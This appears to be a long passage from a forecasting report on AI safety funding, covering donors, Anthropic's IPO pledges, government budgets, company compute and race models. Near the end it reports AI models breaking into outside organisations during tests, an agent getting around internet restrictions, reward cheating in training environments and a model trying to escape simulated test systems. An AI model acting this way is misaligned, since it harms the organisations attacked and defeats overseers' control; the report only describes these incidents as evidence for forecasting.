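Spending stopped growing early but stayed at the higher level. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed a 9% cut to funding for health security, a wider category that includes pandemics and chemical and nuclear threats. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018), this was the largest cut proposed in more than a decade, and Congress rejected many parts of it.

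Flat budgets lose value to inflation, and some programmes' budgets fell even before adjusting for inflation. A federal programme that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies received $918 million in 2003 and $735 million in 2023. Trust for America's Health (2024), a group that campaigns for more such funding, estimates the loss at about half after inflation. The budget was still $735 million in 2026, according to the group's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). Funding for research on mosquito-borne viruses has been even less stable, with booms after outbreaks followed by busts, according to *Emergence of Arboviruses in the United States*.

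Biodefence has the same problem of definition as AI safety. Sell and Watson found that 88% of the civilian budget proposed for 2014 was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as general research on infectious disease. Spending on programmes with no other purpose, again without BioShield, fell by 29% between 2006 and 2012, while the wider total fell by only 5%. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) reported that the government still had no systematic account of its health security programmes. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gave an official biodefence total of $12.1 billion for 2022, using a definition that includes pandemic preparedness. If that number is joined to the earlier series, spending appears to double, but much of the increase may come from the wider definition.

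The comparison with biodefence is most useful for government spending on AI safety. A frightening event can raise a budget several times over within a year or two, and the AI incidents of 2026 could have that effect. The biodefence record suggests that spending would then level off, so a forecaster should not extrapolate from the years of fastest growth. She should also check what the money is for, since less than 2% of the biodefence money from 2001 to 2008 was for preventing anyone from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

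The comparison is weaker for the field as a whole. Biodefence spending jumped after two attacks in the same autumn, whereas safety papers have increased every year since 2019. AI models are also becoming more capable, so the reasons to work on safety may keep growing, unlike the reasons for biodefence. The biodefence figures cover only one government's spending, while AI safety also depends on companies and private donors, whose budgets can keep rising after a government's has levelled off.

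## Forecasting money from donors and governments

Charitable giving for AI safety has grown so much that a curve fitted to its early years would have been of little use. The estimate of about $9 million in the first section was for 2017. In 2023, the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, gave about $4 million. Between 2014 and 2024, the annual total from such funds rose by an average of $13 million a year. At that pace, it would have grown from $80 million in 2023 to about $120 million in 2026, but one rough estimate of donations in 2026 is $1.6 billion.

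Some of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the older totals cover only work on risks from advanced AI. But much of the growth is real and came from a few wealthy people deciding to give more. Forecasters therefore do better to consider each large donor separately.

### The main donors in 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. As Transformer explains, it began as a way to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The amounts for the other four funders in the table come from their own announcements and websites.

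| Funder | Amount for 2026 | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1.2 billion | Outside estimate of its AI safety giving |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | about $350 million | The $177 million it moved in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $1 billion | Plan for all causes, with $130 million granted by July |
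| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | up to $100 million | Plan, which may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Plan |

The first row matters most and is among the least certain. Coefficient does not publish all its grants. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and is more than doubling its AI safety giving in 2026. If the 2026 amount is $1.2 billion, the 2025 amount was less than $600 million, which could still have been more than half of everything Coefficient gave that year. Up to 2023, AI safety had received about 12% of its money. The share could have grown that much, but a cautious forecaster would allow for a 2026 amount several hundred million dollars lower.

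The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. Its "AI resilience" programme is only one of its four areas, and it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Counting the Foundation's whole $1 billion as safety funding would seriously overstate the total.

The table also mixes money at different stages. A pledge is a promise to give, a grant is an award to a particular recipient, and spending happens when the recipient pays for work. Only the spending in a given year pays for that year's research. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI to use over five years. A list of grants would show all of it in 2021 and nothing afterwards, although the centre had about $2.2 million a year to spend. In the same year the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, received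 a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, far more than all the large safety funds together gave in any year up to 2024. A forecaster should spread such sums over the years in which the recipients will probably spend them.

Money that passes through several funds is easy to count more than once. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money has come from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all help to pay for Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme that expected to give about $20 million in its first round. A dollar from Moskovitz could therefore appear in the totals of three funds before it reaches a researcher. Longview creates a similar problem, because it mostly recommends grants to donors who may report the same gifts themselves. Forecasters can avoid double counting by recording only what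 the original donors give or only what the organisations doing the work receive.

Reported totals for even a single funder's past giving can vary with the wording. In March 2026, Transformer compared the Anthropic founders' pledges with everything Coefficient had ever given away, which implies a total of about $4 billion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published that November, Coefficient has "directed" more than $8 billion since 2014. Eight months of grants are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the larger total may include gifts that Coefficient arranged for other donors.

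### How a few donors make the total fragile

If the estimates for 2026 are right, Coefficient provides about three quarters of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Halving its safety grants would reduce the total by more than a third, even if every other donor kept giving as before.

Suppose any given donor has a 10% chance of stopping within a few years. If one donor provides 75% of the money, there is a 10% chance of losing at least that much. If ten equal donors decide independently, at least eight would have to stop for a loss that large, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. The expected total is the same in both cases, so a forecast that gives only an average doesn't show this difference in risk.

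Real donors are not independent either. KSL reports that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit last year. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. A collapse in the value of AI companies would hurt both funders and Anthropic's employees at once.

The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly a large donor can disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022. By August it had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, a research non-profit, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. At that rate, it would have granted about $64 million in a year, more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the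 donations received after 11 August, and others never got the money they had been promised. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud (KSL).

A forecaster in the summer of 2022 could not have known about the fraud, but she could have seen that the money depended on one young company in a volatile industry and prepared a second forecast without it. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that money from Anthropic's employees would be safer in one respect, because they earned their shares legitimately and so nobody could claw back what they had already donated, even if the AI industry collapsed. Future gifts would still shrink if the share price fell.

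### How much Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026). The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November (Faisal, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, 2026).

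Four pots of shares could go to charity:

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Founders may change their minds |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | about $20 billion | Employees have to carry them out |
| Company's match for employees | about 550 million | about $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
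| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | about $70 billion | Anthropic chooses what to support |

The founders' row uses their holdings of about 1.69 billion shares, which Sataua (2026) took from the company's IPO filing in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The rows for employees and the match adapt an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. That estimate uses a price of about $95 a share. The headline's $156 billion covers the fund, the employees and the match, but not the founders.

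The four pots add up to about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the company before the IPO. As a check, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports the company's own figure as roughly 20%.

The employees' pledges are the least certain number in the table, but the filing gives a range for the pledges that Anthropic will match. Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares for the match. It adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give and one for each share that newer employees give. The matched pledges must therefore total between about 183 million shares, if all of them qualify for the three-for-one rate, and 550 million, if none do. One earlier guess, that employees had pledged 65% of their equity, would mean about 2.6 billion shares, so either the guess is far too high or most of the pledges fall outside the match.

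### From pledges to yearly safety money

Early in 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a value of $60 billion, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum made a rough forecast of its founders' and employees' donations:

**$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year**

In this estimate, founders and employees own 30% of the company, and half of their shares have vested, meaning the shares are theirs to keep. A fifth of these holders each give away a fifth of their vested shares. Dividing by four spreads the gifts over four years. The company's match would raise the result to $180 million at one-to-one or $360 million at three-to-one.

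This forecast covers all charitable causes, so a forecaster of safety work also needs to estimate the share that goes to safety. If Anthropic's donors gave the same 12% share to safety as Open Philanthropy did up to 2023, the $90 million would provide about $11 million a year.

At the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same fractions give $2.25 billion a year for all causes before the match, and $270 million for safety. The increase in valuation alone made the forecast 25 times larger in less than two years.

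Some of the fractions also need updating. The forecast assumed that the founders and employees, who still own roughly 30% of the company, would give away only 4% of their vested shares (a fifth of a fifth). They have now pledged more than a quarter of everything they own, largely because the founders promised so much. According to Hürriyet Daily News, about half of the employees take part in the matching scheme, compared with the fifth of holders in the old forecast.

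It is now simpler to start from the pledges. At the IPO price, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $178 billion. Suppose that donors carry out 60% of this, that 15% of the gifts go to AI safety, and that recipients spend the money evenly over ten years:

**$178 billion × 0.6 × 0.15 ÷ 10 = $1.6 billion a year**

That would double the philanthropic money available in 2026. However, the three new fractions are guesses, and the table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

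| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Resulting safety money per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price when donors give | half the IPO price | IPO price | double the IPO price | $0.8–3.2 billion |
| Pledges that donors carry out | 25% | 60% | 90% | $0.7–2.4 billion |
| Share of gifts that goes to safety | 5% | 15% | 30% | $0.5–3.2 billion |
| Years over which recipients spend the money | 20 | 10 | 5 | $0.8–3.2 billion |

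With these ranges, the safety share matters most, because it changes the answer sixfold. But if the share price could fall by three quarters as well as double, the price would matter more, because it would change the answer eightfold. The price's recent history supports a wide range. In January 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each of the seven founders, which made their pledge worth about $21 billion. Although the founders did not promise a larger fraction after that, the pledge was worth about $38 billion in Transformer's March estimate, $79 billion in Sataua's October estimate and $112 billion at the IPO price.

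The calculation leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which probably won't do much for safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, with workers who lose out because of AI as the main example. If 5% of the fund's $70 billion went to safety over ten years, that would add $350 million a year. The fund could also grow, since Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline.

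Very little of the money can arrive before the middle of 2027. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, according to KSL. The founders already have some cash, since each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the IPO, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The planned sales total $1.8 billion, or just over 1% of the founders' holdings.

### Whether donors will keep their promises

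In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the timing and recipients are undecided. Past promises by billionaires give some reason for doubt. Many technology leaders have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth, but Fore reports that critics complain most signatories have yet to follow through. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and need time to decide. He still expected Anthropic's founders to keep their word eventually.

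There are also reasons to expect faster giving this time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives had given away nearly everything, but he thought the dangers and promise of AI should make these donors act more urgently. The company's match gives employees a further incentive. The founders also have little need to keep their shares to control the company. Under the arrangement Sataua describes, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is used.

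A completed donation can still take years to reach a researcher. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that hold charitable money until the donor recommends a recipient. Once the money is in the fund, the donor has kept the pledge and the company has paid its match, but no charity has received anything. A forecaster who counts the gift at this point will predict the spending too early.

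It is less certain which causes the donors will support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth, which suggests giving to relieve poverty and unemployment as much as to AI safety. KSL describes charities for global health, cash transfers and wild animals preparing for the same money. But TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of it would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. Effective altruists also fund malaria nets and animal welfare, so the interviews don't show what share would go to AI safety.

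Like the reader who replied to Kaufman, Transformer expects little of the money to go to campaigns to halt AI development. Model testing, moderate policy work and alignment research are more likely to benefit, but some of the organisations that do this work may be unable to take the money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it accepts no donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, two other non-profits, have no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. If more organisations follow METR's example, total funding could rise while independent testers still depend on the same few donors.

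New money can also change what existing donors do. If Coefficient left alignment research to Anthropic's employees and moved its own grants elsewhere, total safety funding would rise by less than the employees gave. So far Coefficient seems to be doing the opposite. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends.

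As a rough forecast, philanthropic money for safety in 2028 will be about $2 billion if existing donors stay at $1.6 billion and Anthropic's donors add $0.5 billion. It will be about $7 billion if existing donors increase their giving for two years at the recent rate of about 60% a year and Anthropic's donors add $3.2 billion. The upper figure may count some money twice, because part of Coefficient's wealth is Anthropic stock. A fall in AI share prices could push the total below the lower figure.

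### What governments spend and what moves their budgets

Britain made the clearest recent commitment on 24 October 2026, when it pledged an additional £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful AI models before release (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times). At recent exchange rates this is roughly $160 million, about a tenth of what philanthropists may give in 2026. The pledge is a total, not a yearly budget, so it adds £40 million a year if the institute spends it over three years.

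The same package includes £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This money is harder to classify because the lab would help if someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, but it would do the same work against natural outbreaks. A forecaster should count only part of the money, or leave it out and say so.

Comparable figures for the United States are older and smaller. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The government therefore contributed about $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of the NSF's yearly budget for computer science. Listing the full $20 million as public money and the $5 million as philanthropy would again be double counting.

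Public money for safety is often part of a larger programme. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the main British funder of research, announced £117 million for training doctoral students in AI. Its priorities included responsible and trustworthy AI, health, agriculture and defence. The share that goes to safety depends on what the students choose to study, which nobody knew at the time of the announcement. These British and American sums are not a world total, since they exclude the European Union, China and every other government.

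Incidents seem to have influenced the British decision. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during tests, and in September it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website for health statistics. On 22 October, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government can hardly have designed the whole package in two days, so the earlier incidents probably mattered more.

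The timing of an incident relative to the budget also matters. The announcement came four days before Britain's annual budget. An incident just before a budget can affect spending almost at once, but if it happens just after, new spending may have to wait a year unless the government finds emergency money.

Elections also make government funding uncertain, because a new government can change both the amount and its purpose. Some donors are trying to influence the result. Transformer reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs American candidates who support AI safety regulation. A forecaster who can't predict an election can still forecast the budget under each likely winner.

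The same approach works for incidents. Suppose a government agency has $100 million a year for AI safety, and each year there is a 30% chance of an incident that makes the government double the budget. After three years, there is a 34% chance that the budget is still $100 million, a 44% chance that it is $200 million, and a 22% chance that it is $400 million or more. The average is $220 million, but a planner learns more from the three possibilities. The American biodefence budget levelled off after its first large jump, so a forecaster should probably give a second doubling a lower probability than the first.

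### How to count donated computing power

Some support comes as computing power rather than cash. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years, which they will use through British cloud companies. Recipients include projects led by Oxford and University College London, as well as Imperial College London. The research is on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

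For a yearly forecast, the pledge counts as $50 million rather than $250 million. Even this may overstate its value, because computing power is worth less than the same amount in cash to a laboratory that would rather have hired people. The computing power may also cost Nvidia less than the advertised value.

The gift adds researchers only if it frees money for salaries. For example, a laboratory with a budget of $3 million can employ ten researchers if each costs $200,000 in salary and overheads and $100,000 in computing power. If a donor provides all the computing power, the same budget can pay for 15 researchers, as long as the laboratory can find five more good people. The donor would need to provide $1.5 million of computing power for all 15. In the formula from the first section, the gift reduces c, the cost of one researcher, from $300,000 to $200,000.

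The same gift frees no money for salaries at a university group that never had money for computing power. The group can run larger experiments, which may make its existing researchers more productive, or run AI systems that do some of the research. A headcount would not include the gain in productivity, and the AI systems' research belongs under A, the work of AI systems. To avoid counting the gift twice, a forecaster should record the computing power separately from cash and then decide, for each recipient, whether it lowers the cost of researchers or adds to AI systems' work.

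## Forecasting what AI companies will do

AI companies probably pay for more safety work than donors or governments do, but no company publishes a safety budget that forecasters could compare with another company's. Anthropic has come closest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), it estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July.

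Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of running its Claude models for customers (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*, 2026). If between a third and two thirds of that money went to research, and the July week was typical, Anthropic's safety work uses $360–720 million of computing power a year. Three companies spending that much would together spend $1.1–2.1 billion a year, not counting salaries, compared with the $1.6 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026.

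The 6% depends on what Anthropic calls safety work, because the same engineering often serves both safety and sales. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks where a model could earn its reward by cheating. Customers who pay for working code want the cheating gone, but fixing the environments also matters for safety. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the model tried to break out of simulated test systems and attack others to a greater degree than its ordinary models did. A company could list the people who fix such environments under safety, product quality or neither.

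### What outsiders can infer

Staff lists give the most direct estimate, with a large error: Olson's count for four companies was three and a half times McAleese's.

A forecaster can estimate the minimum number of safety researchers at AI companies by counting the employees who published at least one safety paper in a year. Those who published several probably work on safety full-time. The count will be more complete if it includes research on the companies' own websites, such as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which a search of conference papers may miss. It will still leave out people who guard a company's computers or monitor its models, because they rarely publish.

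Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The card shows which kinds of work the company does, and a new test is evidence that somebody built it, but the card seldom includes how many people were involved. It can also make the company's safeguards and testing look better than they are. Anthropic has admitted that its audits before release gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour that its models later showed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard the company announced in May 2025 had an eleven-month gap, which ended in April 2026.

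Better data may come if companies adopt a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) to log every use of their computing power and publish the totals by category. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could cheat under the basic version, and estimate that stronger audits would limit the error to about 6%. Because their purpose is to verify a slowdown, they mainly separate work on capabilities from everything else. Measuring the share used for safety would require a separate category, and if their 6% means percentage points, the error would be as large as the share Anthropic reported.

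### Customers, courts and recruits

AI companies have selfish reasons to pay for safety. One is that large customers can ask for evidence of safety and leave if they don't get it. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Another reason is that fixing a model after release is expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that abilities discovered after release could force the company to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense".

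So far there is little sign that customers punish failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, yet in September the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. A twelve-month comparison could hide a recent change in customers' spending. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, but the slowdown could have many causes.

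Liability matters most when the victims are not customers. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage to outsiders. If courts would make a profit-seeking company pay for a tenth of the damage, the precaution would save the company $20 million, so it would skip the precaution. If courts would make it pay for half, it would save $100 million and take the precaution. Insurance creates the same incentive if the insurer checks precautions and charges careless companies more, but a flat premium removes it.

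Anthropic says in its prospectus that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The threat of lawsuits is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants new AI laws to leave liability intact but does not think liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

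Amodei also thinks that competition for staff can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may cite a practice to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Amodei is also recalling events in which he has a stake, and his account is evidence that companies became interested in a practice, but not that they spent money on it.

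### Why a company may still spend too little

The same essay points to a weakness in the commercial case. Amodei considers it a benefit that other companies can adopt Anthropic's published safety methods. This is good for the world, but a company that gives a method away earns only a small part of the method's value, so it has less reason to fund the next one.

Safety work can also delay releases. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), so a six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead.

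*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is small, capability varies little between teams, so a team can greatly increase its chance of winning by cutting precautions.

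A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

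**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for three states of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
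| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to beat the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it takes a tenth of full precautions. AI companies publish their models' test scores, so this case is probably the closest to reality, and it suggests that safety shares will fall if the leading companies become equally capable.

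The model covers precautions in a single race and doesn't predict how many people will work on safety. It also makes three assumptions that could be false: that one winner takes everything, that precautions only slow a team down, and that nobody punishes a careless team before the race ends.

### Conditions that weaken the race

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries or mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to companies and considers having them promise to share very large profits, which would make losing the race less bad.

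The risk of punishment during the race can also change whether companies take precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), companies that skip precautions develop faster but earn nothing from their products if they are caught. For example, two careful companies might split a market evenly. If one drops its precautions and works twice as fast, it takes two thirds of the market unless it is caught. If precautions are free, dropping them is no longer more profitable once the chance of being caught reaches 25%. If precautions cost each company a tenth of the market's value, the chance has to reach 40%. A large final prize for the winner would raise both thresholds.

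The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI companies' failures are likely to be exposed, but slowly. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Google reported in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

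Carelessness can also ruin the careless company's own project. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how large that risk must be to deter carelessness in a race between two developers who are either always careful or always careless. Both end up careless if the risk of failure is below 51.5%, and careful if it is above 92.1%. In between, each does best to copy the other, so two companies could settle into either habit, and a law or an agreement might move them from one to the other. The percentages come from the payoffs chosen for the game and do not estimate any real company's risk. Still, the wide middle range means that similar companies under similar conditions could have very different safety budgets.

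*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar split when two companies can change speed at any time. In its cautious outcome, the company behind races to catch up, while the leader advances its AI a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all favour this outcome. But racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can.

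A company may also be able to do more safety work without slowing its capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can take computing power for safety from serving customers instead of from capabilities work. In his simulations, doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under milder assumptions. These figures depend on his assumptions about how well safety research works. His model implies that a rich company with spare computing power has more room to raise its safety share than the race model allows, if it will accept lower sales.

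### Promises and conduct

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" for a four-year project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people (quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024). The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The *New Yorker* later investigated and put the share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

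The promise was also vague. Quartz reports that, according to one of Fortune's sources, OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If it meant 5% a year, and OpenAI's computing power had tripled within a year, the team's 5% of the 2023 stock would have been under 2% of the new total. A very low share might then have technically met the promise, though that would not explain the refusals.

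When OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, it folded the team's safety work into wider research, Goldman (2024) reported. But both of the team's leaders resigned, and in August Fortune (2024) named eight other people who had left. Some may have continued safety work elsewhere, in which case the field lost less than OpenAI did. If the *New Yorker* was right, a forecaster who assumed the team would get the full 20% would have overestimated its computing power by a factor of ten or more.

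*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies promise a quarter of their computing power to safety work once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. That specifies when the promise takes effect more clearly than OpenAI did, but the promise would still need a definition of safety work and someone to check it.

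Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules first published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic openly dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the race model's public case, where a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

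Nine months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which its weakened promise did not require. He said that no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Written commitments therefore predicted conduct poorly, since the company first did less than it had promised and then did more. Forecasters should give more weight to staff and computing power that have already been reassigned.

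### What the incidents of 2026 changed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins by its own models, and Meta reported one in August. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more training in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and then halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks and suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It restarted most of this work after building software that detects and blocks attempts to escape.

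A pause can increase cumulative safety work indirectly, by delaying the deadline. If the whole field has 1,370 FTEs, a six-week delay allows about 160 more FTE-years. But the first company to get there sets the deadline, so a pause at one company adds little if its rivals carry on.

A company adds safety work directly when it moves staff to it. Anthropic reported in August that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, before the July disclosures, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as part of the response to the summer's events. The reassignment was temporary. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

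Only part of that effort counts as safety work under this report's definition. Stopping a thief from copying a dangerous model or stopping the model from breaking out clearly counts, but keeping Claude online for customers does not, and protecting their personal data mostly prevents smaller harms. Anthropic did not publish how the effort was divided among these tasks. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about 38 FTE-years of work. If a third of that was security, about 13 FTE-years count as safety work.

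The reassignment in November could be larger. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. A hundred people would add 100 FTEs if they stayed for a year, more than double the 40 safety researchers McAleese counted at the company. They would add only about 12 if they returned to their old work after six weeks.

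It is hard to predict whether the engineers Anthropic moved to safety work will stay there. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the new measures as experiments and that the delay could be extended. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Shareholders who have lost money may want those engineers back on products. But the company has moved staff to safety twice in eight months, so a forecaster might expect repeated surges and use the average over several years.

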